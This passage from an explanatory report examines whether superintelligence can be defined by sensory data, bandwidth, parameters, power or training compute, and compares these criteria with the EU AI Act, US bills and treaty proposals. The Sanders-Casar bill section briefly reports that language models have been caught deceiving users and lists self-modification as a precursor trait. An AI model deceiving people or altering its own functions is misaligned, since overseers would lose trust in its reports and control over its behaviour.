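He has since changed both figures. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he assumed only one byte a second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to about 10^14 bytes. In Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes too, or 400,000 years of reading. By these figures, the child and the model take in roughly the same amount of data. Comparing the new figure for vision with the old one for text gives a ratio of about six in the child's favour, but that mixes two versions of the calculation.

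The lower figure for vision is probably the better one. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that each optic nerve carries at most about 100 megabits a second, based on a million fibres that each send 50 spikes a second at 2 bits per spike. The maximum for both eyes is therefore about 25 megabytes a second, close to LeCun's original figure of 20 megabytes a second. Fibres average 50 spikes a second only when the eye sees something particularly stimulating, so the average rate over a child's 16,000 hours would be lower.

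The usual objection is that visual data is highly redundant, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike and most of what a child sees at one moment was there the moment before. Fridman suggested in the podcast that language, by contrast, is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replies in The Next Web that video is redundant but rich in information about how the world works, such as how objects fall.

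He may be right, but his own research makes the byte count look less important. He found that networks trained to fill in the missing parts of a picture, pixel by pixel, didn't learn very useful representations. In his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network converts a complete picture into an abstract description, another does the same for a damaged copy, and a third learns to predict the first description from the second. The system can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the texture of a carpet. The byte count is a poor measure of what a system learns if good learners discard most of the bytes they receive.

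Zheng and Meister give an example in which removing the redundancy leaves almost no information. Researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual systems partly rewired to match. The edges a kitten sees normally span all 180 degrees of orientation, but here they spanned only about 40. Even if the kittens adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from an enormous amount of visual data. This estimate covers only one simple statistic, though, and learning what happens when a cup goes over the edge of a table must take more.

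### People who cannot see

People born blind receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, yet they are generally intelligent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that comparisons like LeCun's should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that leading AI models train on.

Hearing does not make up for the visual data a blind child lacks. Each auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres. At LeCun's rate of one byte a second per fibre, a blind child would receive about 3.5 × 10^12 bytes through both ears by the age of four. That is roughly one-thirtieth of what a sighted child receives through the eyes and less than a fifth of the 2024 figure for a language model's text. Touch adds more data, but nobody attributes blind children's intelligence to it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months,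 graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books.

This nearly rules out requiring a particular sense or a minimum amount of sensory data. It counts less against LeCun's broader view, because blind children still explore the world by touching and moving things. He also told Fridman that the "reality" an AI learns from could be a simulation. He thinks intelligence needs an environment richer than text, in which a system can learn what its actions do.

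LeCun's argument concerns what a system learns from, while the sample condition concerns what it processes when somebody inspects it. An adult who goes blind keeps what sight taught them. Similarly, a model could learn physics from years of video, as LeCun recommends, and still fail the condition because it then works entirely in text.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, compared how much information people take in with how much they use. They estimate that a cone, a cell in the eye that detects light and colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits a second. Human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits a second.

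Researchers measure behaviour in bits from the number of different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two a second. English words average about five characters, and each character carries only about one bit because English is predictable. So the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

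Slow finger movements don't explain the result, because rates are also low when people are only taking in information. In one form of competitive Rubik's cube, players study the cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took in the arrangement, which amounts to 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. Rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance, so 10 bits a second is only a rough average.

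The estimate of 10 bits a second also covers only some of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told Zimmer (2024), a reporter for the *New York Times*, that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the focus of most definitions of intelligence. But the estimate is a poor starting point for setting the data rate of a walking robot.

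These results make bandwidth a bad criterion, partly because it varies so much with where one measures it. Suppose a definition required a system to process at least a gigabit a second. A person would pass at the cones of one eye, but fall short by a factor of ten at the optic nerve and by a factor of 100 million at the keyboard. Whoever wrote the definition would have to choose one of these points for people and an equivalent point for machines, which have no optic nerve.

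The choice can also reverse LeCun's comparison. If a four-year-old has absorbed 10 bits per waking second, the total is 72 megabytes, or about 1/280,000 of the text in his 2024 calculation. On that measure, children are remarkable for how much they learn from so little data. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. This assumes that nothing enters long-term memory by a faster, unconscious route. They know of no convincing evidence for such a route, but admit that one is possible.

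The criterion would work no better if it measured a machine's behaviour instead of its sensors. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words, or 375 bits at one bit per character. That is nearly 40 times the typist's rate, and it would be the same whether the chatbot wrote a brilliant essay or a dull one. Zheng and Meister mention that organisers of tournaments in the video game StarCraft let machines play against people only after limiting how many actions the machines can take per second. Without the limit, a machine could win partly by being faster, and a win would be weaker evidence of how well it plans.

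### DeepMind's tests of perception

Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten broad abilities, including perception, and propose to test AI systems and people on the same tasks instead of using data rates. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score for each ability would be the percentage of those people it beats. The paper only proposes the tests and contains no results for real systems.

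For sight and hearing, they list both simple abilities, such as detecting edges or judging pitch, and more complex ones, such as following the events in a video. They define multi-sensory integration as combining information from several modalities, and they want testers to measure it "for each combination of modalities". This is demanding because each combination would need its own tasks and human results, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Sight, hearing and text form four combinations (three pairs and one set of three). The five traditional senses form 26, and adding text makes 57.

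Burnell and colleagues suggest that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but they don't cover these senses in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. They add in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one will probably bring some benefit. The sample definition requires smell, even though about one person in twenty has little or no sense of smell and isn't considered less intelligent for it.

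The plan also measures only what a system can do, so a machine that kept its senses in separate networks could get full marks for integration. The plan puts control of a body under a different heading, "generation", with writing and speaking, so the perception score wouldn't show whether the machine can act and then sense what happened.

The simplest method Burnell and colleagues mention for combining test results is to pool the scores from all the tasks for an ability. A system could then do very well at sight and hearing separately, fail nearly every task that requires both, and still get a respectable overall score for perception. A definition that depends on sensory integration would need a separate minimum score for it.

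### Situation perception

In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) argue that superintelligence requires "situation perception", the ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. Its three parts are predicting in abstract terms what will happen, compressing long experience into memory, and learning by choosing actions and observing the results. Despite its name, this ability has little to do with the number of senses a system has.

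In the cycle they describe, the system adds each new observation to a compressed memory and uses the memory to estimate its present situation. It then simulates the outcome of each possible action, chooses one, and compares the actual outcome with its prediction. It uses the difference to correct both its memory and its model of the world. LeCun wants something similar. According to Brown University (2026), he said in a lecture that a system able to predict the results of its actions could use those predictions to plan, and that building one would require images, video, audio and other noisy data that developers of language models tend to ignore.

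The important step is to go from predicting what usually comes next to predicting the effect of an action. Someone who has only watched a street knows that open umbrellas go with wet pavements, but they have to understand the cause to know that opening an umbrella on a dry day won't make the pavement wet. Yuan and Chua write the two kinds of prediction as P(z′ | z) and P(z′ | z, do(a)) respectively, where z is the present situation, z′ is the next one, and a is an action that the system itself takes.

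Three tests have been suggested for sensory integration. In the Apple Test, the system must predict what happens when somebody lets go of an apple. In the Game Test, it must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing. In the False-Belief Test, it must predict where a person will look for an object that somebody else moved while that person was away.

Yuan and Chua give good reasons to think these abilities are useful, but don't show that they are necessary. They ran no experiments, and a convincing case would need evidence that systems without the abilities reach a limit that other systems pass. Their tests may also be less demanding than they expect. GPT-6 Astra, with one harness, solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, which is very close to the Game Test. Either Astra already has a good deal of situation perception, or a system can pass the Game Test without it.

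Even if Yuan and Chua are right, their argument does not support a five-senses rule. In their equations, the observation can be any kind of data, so a system could go through the whole cycle in a text adventure, typing commands and reading the results. A tester can also present all three tests in writing, although Yuan and Chua would object that describing how an apple falls is different from having a model that predicts it.

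### Mathematics and cars

Some of the strongest results in AI are in research mathematics, where a system can receive the problem and write the proof as text. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, can then verify the proof without sensors. Diagrams help people think about geometry, but a valid proof doesn't depend on them. A system that did only mathematics would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence, but it would show that a system can far exceed most people's ability in one of the most demanding intellectual fields without any of the four things that "sensory integration" can mean.

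Driverless cars have all four. The sixth generation of Waymo's driving system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and external microphones. If each camera produced 180 megabytes a second, as in the earlier example, the car would receive as much raw visual data in about 14 hours as LeCun's child does in four years. The car combines its sensors' data to track the vehicles and people around it. It steers, brakes and senses the result many times a second, but it can't explain a joke or plan a holiday.

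| | Text-only mathematics system | Driverless car | Person born blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Text | Several | Four of the traditional five |
| Sensory data rate | Close to zero | Far above a person's | Far below a sighted person's |
| Combines its inputs | Nothing to combine | Yes | Yes |
| Body that acts and senses the result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Range of abilities | Narrow | Narrow | General |

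Supporters of embodiment, the view that intelligence needs a body, can fairly reply to the mathematics example that they never claimed mathematics needs one. LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. On this view, it is no surprise that a machine does well at proofs before it can clear a table. A ten-year-old learns to load a dishwasher in minutes, and a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun pointed out in Paris in 2026 that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere a person could.

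The reply matters because much human work is physical. Nurses, electricians and cooks use their hands, but they also notice small changes, predict what will happen and revise their plans, which are cognitive tasks. A system that could prove any theorem but couldn't find a leak behind a wall would not meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI. It might direct a human plumber by text, but it would depend on the plumber's eyes and hands.

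A definition could account for the embodiment argument by including physical tasks in its tests, such as finding a leak, cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, or looking after a patient for a night. A robot that found the leak with an acoustic sensor and a thermal camera should pass, even if it had no sense of taste. The argument therefore supports testing whether a system can do physical work, but it doesn't establish which sensors a definition should require, and a fixed list could exclude the machine that does the job best.

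## Writing the threshold into a law or treaty

No law or prominent treaty draft seems to define superintelligence by parameter count, power draw or sensory integration. Lawmakers do set engineering thresholds for advanced AI in general, and most use training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds such thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order that has since lapsed, and reports that Britain is developing looser rules around similar figures.

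### Why drafters chose training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the total training computation in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes for each active parameter and token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. Training then calculates how much the prediction's error depends on the parameter and on the input, which takes about 2 FLOP each. The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. But legal thresholds are usually powers of ten, so a small error rarely matters.

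Suppose two developers each train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. One model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. The other is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token.

- Dense: 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- Mixture of experts: 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

A threshold based on total parameters would treat the two models alike. Their compute differs by a factor of 20, and the two most common legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, fall between the two values.

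A compute threshold is harder to get around than a parameter threshold. A developer can stay under a parameter threshold by training a smaller model for longer, but halving the parameters and doubling the training tokens leaves compute unchanged. Inspectors can also check reported compute against hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed achieved. At 40% of top speed, training the dense model in 100 days would take about 35,000 H100s, and training the mixture-of-experts model would take about 1,700. If a developer understated the number of tokens, the hardware records would show more compute than the reported training run needed.

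A compute threshold also exempts most small organisations without naming them, because compute is expensive. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the dense model's training run would cost about $170 million and the other model's about $8 million. A power threshold would be much less precise. If each chip drew 1,594 watts, as in the imaginary data centre, the dense run would draw at most about 56 megawatts, so a law with a one-gigawatt threshold would not cover it.

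This explains why officials who wanted a number in advance found compute convenient. It doesn't show that compute tracks capability or risk, which is disputed.

### The EU AI Act

The existing law closest to the sample definition is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which lists parameters, energy and modalities together. The Act has no category for superintelligence. Its strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a classification based mainly on capability. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

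Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. This duty can begin before training ends, since a developer usually knows its training plan, although Ansari writes that compute rules impose their duties when the training run is complete. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

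A presumption is weaker than a definition, because the developer can contest it. It may argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

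- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or stand-ins such as its estimated cost, duration or energy consumption
- the kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each kind
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including of autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks
- reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users

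All three conditions of the sample definition have a counterpart in this list. But while a system must have 10^14 parameters to meet the sample definition, Annex XIII sets no minimum for parameters, data or energy. The Commission weighs these alongside test results, so it could designate a small text-only model or decline to designate an enormous one that performed badly. The energy in Annex XIII is the total used for training, so the Commission doesn't have to determine how much power a finished model draws.

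The list contains one presumption of its own, that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This doesn't settle whether the model poses a systemic risk, because market impact is only one of the considerations.

Parameters appear again in Recital 98, which concerns the broader category of general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the recital, a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data, using a method in which the data itself supplies the correct answers. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties by themselves. The billion-parameter marker is 100,000 times lower than the sample threshold, which is reasonable for a category meant to include ordinary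 chatbots.

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute figure fits well with the recital, because by C = 6ND a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion used for the recent small model that Morris and colleagues mention.

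The guidelines are based on what a model can output, whereas the sample definition counts senses. Language can express the answer to almost any question, so a model that produces it can at least attempt many kinds of task. A driverless car has many more sensors, but its steering commands are useful only for driving. The Commission still treats its marker as an indication that can be wrong. One of its examples is a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP of compute. The model meets the marker because it generates text, but it does only one thing and so isn't general-purpose. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't meet the marker.

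| Provision | What it refers to | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Presumes high-impact capabilities, though the developer can contest this |
| Annex XIII | Parameters, data, compute or energy, modalities, benchmarks, reach | Informs the Commission's decision to designate a model |
| Recital 98 | At least a billion parameters and a large amount of data | Helps to interpret "general-purpose" |
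| 2025 guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, with output in language, images or video | Indicates that a model is general-purpose |

This arrangement suits a proxy known to be imperfect, because officials can settle most cases with little effort by checking the number, and can correct the result in either direction. Its main weakness is that the Commission has to notice a model below 10^25 FLOP before it can make a correction, whereas a developer above that threshold has to report itself.

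### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" by both size and capability. The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Because a model's specifications don't show whether it meets the capability condition, the order also set interim reporting thresholds. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected the fear that a fairly small biological model might help somebody design a pathogen.

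Operators also had to report any computing cluster that was linked by fast networking within one data centre and could perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At the 16-bit speed given in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, such a cluster would need about 101,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The US executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California adopted that wording. The EU Act counts only floating-point operations. Read literally, it would let a developer lower the count by doing more of the arithmetic with integers. The Commission could still designate such a model under Annex XIII, but including integer operations in the count would have been simpler.

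California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Every frontier developer must publish certain information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Companies already calculate their revenue, and it shows whether they can afford to comply, but it does not measure what a model can do.

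A Senate bill from the same month, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), contains both a compute threshold and a definition of superintelligence. According to CongressDocket, an "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy. The bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" is based on abilities such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Developers of advanced systems would have to give the Energy Department details of their training and architecture. The text on Congress.wiki bans deployment by anyone who doesn't comply and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill therefore uses compute to choose which systems the department examines, but the examiners would have to recognise superintelligence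 from a system's behaviour.

### The Sanders-Casar bills

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years, so the exact definition of superintelligence matters a great deal.

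Published accounts of the definition disagree. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" people at cognitive work in "a broad range" of areas, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. The announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that only matches people is usually called AGI, so the summary's wording would ban AGI as well. "A broad range" could also be much less than "most". Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify, much as some people argue that they are already AGI. That argument would be harder to make under the announcement's wording. Neither version specifies whether AI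 is to be compared with an average person or an expert.

Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes this criterion as the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The criterion closely resembles the definition in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It and would be just as dangerous to test. All the criteria concern capability, and neither the summary nor the announcement adds a minimum size or power draw.

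The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. The deception test would be very broad, because researchers have already caught language models deceiving users. Unless the bill limits the test to serious or deliberate cases, it could ban many of today's models without anyone having to decide what superintelligence is.

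Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the proposed pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and last until a federal safety and review process was working. Companies would then need approval before deploying such systems. The threshold would only determine whose work had to stop during the pause. It would not define superintelligence, which would be illegal even below 10^25 operations.

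On that account, the pause would start at 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as the EU's presumption. An EU developer that passes this threshold has to notify officials and manage the risks, whereas an American developer would have to stop. A threshold suitable for requiring notification may be too low for requiring a pause. The trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model would avoid the pause, because its developer could train it on about 34 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP.

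A clear number is especially useful when a law carries criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and Landes lists a legally defensible definition among the bill's obstacles. A developer can calculate beforehand whether a run will pass 10^25 operations, but not whether the resulting model will exceed human performance across most domains. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, people who recklessly violate the law could go to prison. Requiring recklessness somewhat reduces the problem of vagueness, because prosecutors would have to show that the person ignored a known risk. They would still have a much easier case against someone who trained past the limit during the pause than against someone whose model turned out more capable than expected.

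In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) published a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres. The bill uses a physical definition, which begins with buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, that an inspector can find by visiting the site. The ban on superintelligence concerns a system that nobody has yet seen, so its drafters had no such list to start from.

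Tom's Guide reported in November that the bill was still in committee. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and some of them are working on other approaches. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, to another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Like a compute threshold, this condition concerns how developers build a model, but human involvement would need a unit of measurement before two auditors could be sure of agreeing on what counts as "little".

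### Computation after training

None of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts inference, the computation a model does when people use it. A developer can improve a finished model's answers without adding training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. Ansari suggests that using more compute at this stage might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. He uses these figures to illustrate the loophole and gives no measured case with them.

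The EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP couldn't simply be extended to inference. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 10^11 FLOP per token. If a customer had it attempt one very hard problem 10,000 times, with 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would process a billion tokens and use about 10^20 FLOP, only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. If the law instead added up every customer's use, the model would reach the threshold after about 100 trillion tokens. A popular service might process that many even if no single customer used it in an unusual way.

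Ansari examines 20 ways to govern inference, such as monitoring how customers use a model and verifying which model a company is running. He finds that companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them, though this rating covers only whether the technology exists. He finds none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to evade control. He made the ratings himself, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

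Developers can also build on an earlier model by fine-tuning it or reusing its components, and a law can address this by stating whose computation counts. California adds the compute used for a developer's later changes to that of the original model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification could by itself exceed the Article 51 threshold without making the company responsible as a new developer.

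### Treaties to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

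They give two main reasons for setting the limits so low. First, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. Second, better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement took effect could be much more capable than one trained with 10^24 today. The limit would ban new models at a fairly ordinary scale, though people could keep using existing ones. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the limit but less than half the EU's threshold.

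These instruments all count training compute, so we can compare them directly. In the table, we apply C = 6ND to the imaginary models and assume that every model generates language.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed agreement | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval | General-purpose | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Banned | General-purpose | Not covered |
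| Trillion parameters, 49 billion active | 5.9 × 10^24 | Banned | General-purpose | Not covered |
| Trillion parameters, dense | 1.2 × 10^26 | Banned | Systemic risk presumed | Frontier model |
| 100 trillion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^26 | Banned | Systemic risk presumed | Frontier model |

The last model meets the size condition in the sample definition, although it has too little training data to perform well. No column contains the word "superintelligence", which Scher and colleagues use for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A laboratory that trained a weak model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break their agreement without building a superintelligence. If somebody found a way to build one with 10^21 FLOP, the training run would be too small to need approval. Partly for that reason, the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms.

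The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It takes the same approach. It presumes the developer's aim, so an official who found an illegal training run would not have to show or claim that the resulting model could destroy humanity.

Both proposals would also ban chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have network links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would therefore reach the limit if they were in the same building. The draft also rates chips by their speed multiplied by the number of bits in each input, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same rating.

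The hardware limit supports the limits on training by making banned runs slow. At full speed, a legal cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. Its owner could therefore start an unapproved run of monitored size fairly easily, but would need about two years to reach the banned range. However, people could secretly combine clusters, and faster algorithms would let them achieve more with the same amount of computation.

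Unlike limits on training, limits on chips also cover inference. The draft treaty restricts how developers improve models, but it exempts prompting and other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Running many copies of a model at once would still require a large cluster, however, and that cluster would have to be in a monitored facility regardless of what its chips were used for. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones.

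Electricity records would be of little use for finding illegal clusters this small. At 1,275 watts per chip, 16 H100s in their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly one fifty-thousandth of a gigawatt. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as one way to locate chips, and it should work for large sites. For small ones, inspectors would need other methods, such as sales records, whistleblowers and tracking new chips from the factory. Tracking is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because only a few companies can make them.

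### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier, according to Roll Call, Trump had said that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

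The order gives SI the meaning that federal law already gives AI. Mondaq summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition sets no minimum size, power or ability, so film recommendation programs and spam filters meet it. The order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, so the change of name gives developers no new duties.

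Under the order, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, is to propose wording for a federal statute, including possible changes to the legal definition of AI. At the start of December 2026, it was unclear whether he had submitted anything or whether his proposal would contain an engineering criterion. Mondaq notes that the order describes SI as "extraordinary frontier technology" that goes beyond imitating or automating human intelligence, so a new definition could be narrower than the present one or add to it.

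A narrower definition would cause problems if SI also replaced AI throughout federal law. Contracts, grants and procurement rules refer to the present definition, and they cover many modest systems. If Congress defined SI as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, rules that now apply to spam filters would no longer cover them. Congress could avoid this by keeping the broad definition and adding a separate category for frontier models, as California has done. Under the new label, companies could be selling the government products officially called "Super Intelligence" while Congress considered a bill to ban superintelligence and imprison its developers. States would also have to decide whether to follow the federal wording, and companies would probably be confused if they didn't, according to Mondaq.

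## Testing a definition against real systems and revising it

A drafter can find many of a definition's faults by testing it on a list of systems before anyone relies on it. The drafter first writes down whether each system should count as a superintelligence, to avoid being tempted to adjust the verdicts to suit the definition. The drafter then applies the definition and counts the ordinary systems it wrongly includes and the superintelligences it wrongly excludes. Finally, the drafter repeats the count with the figures expected for next year's hardware.

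As far as anyone knows, no superintelligence exists yet, so testing a definition against real systems can reveal only whether it includes something it shouldn't. To check whether it also leaves out something it should include, the drafter has to imagine a system that would plainly deserve the label.

### The sample definition on seven systems

The table below includes two hypothetical systems. The first is an efficient ASI that meets Genewein and colleagues' standard with 5 trillion parameters and 100 megawatts, and takes in only text, images and sound. The second is a network of 10^14 random parameters, connected to five kinds of sensor in a gigawatt data centre.

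Three other rows need assumptions. The brain simulation models 10^14 synapses on 10,000 H100s. The gigawatt site has 78,000 servers, each running a different customised chatbot with 8 billion parameters. The fleet has 10,000 kitchen robots that draw 500 watts each. Every robot carries a copy of the same 10-billion-parameter model, which combines data from cameras, microphones, touch sensors and chemical sensors.

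| System | 10^14 parameters | 1 gigawatt | Five senses jointly | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Yes, if synapses count | No (20 W) | Yes | Out | In (wrong) |
| Human-scale brain simulation | Yes, if simulated synapses count | No (16 MW) | No | Out | In (wrong) |
| Gigawatt site, many small models | Only if added together | Yes | No | Out | In (wrong) |
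| Robot fleet | Only if copies are added together | No (5 MW) | Yes | Out | In (wrong) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No known touch, smell or taste | Out | Can't tell |
| Efficient ASI (invented) | No | No | No | Out (wrong) | Out (wrong) |
| Random network (invented) | Yes | Yes | Arguably | In (wrong) | In (wrong) |

The brain isn't an AI system, so the sample wording excludes it anyway, but it is a useful check on the three conditions.

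When its criteria are joined with "and", the definition classifies the systems in the first five rows correctly, but so would a definition that excluded every system. The two invented systems are a harder test, and the definition gets both wrong.

Whether the definition joins its criteria with "and" or "or" also affects how much an inspector needs to know. With "and", one clear failure is enough to exclude Astra, whatever its parameter count and power draw. With "or", the verdict depends on those two figures, which OpenAI hasn't published.

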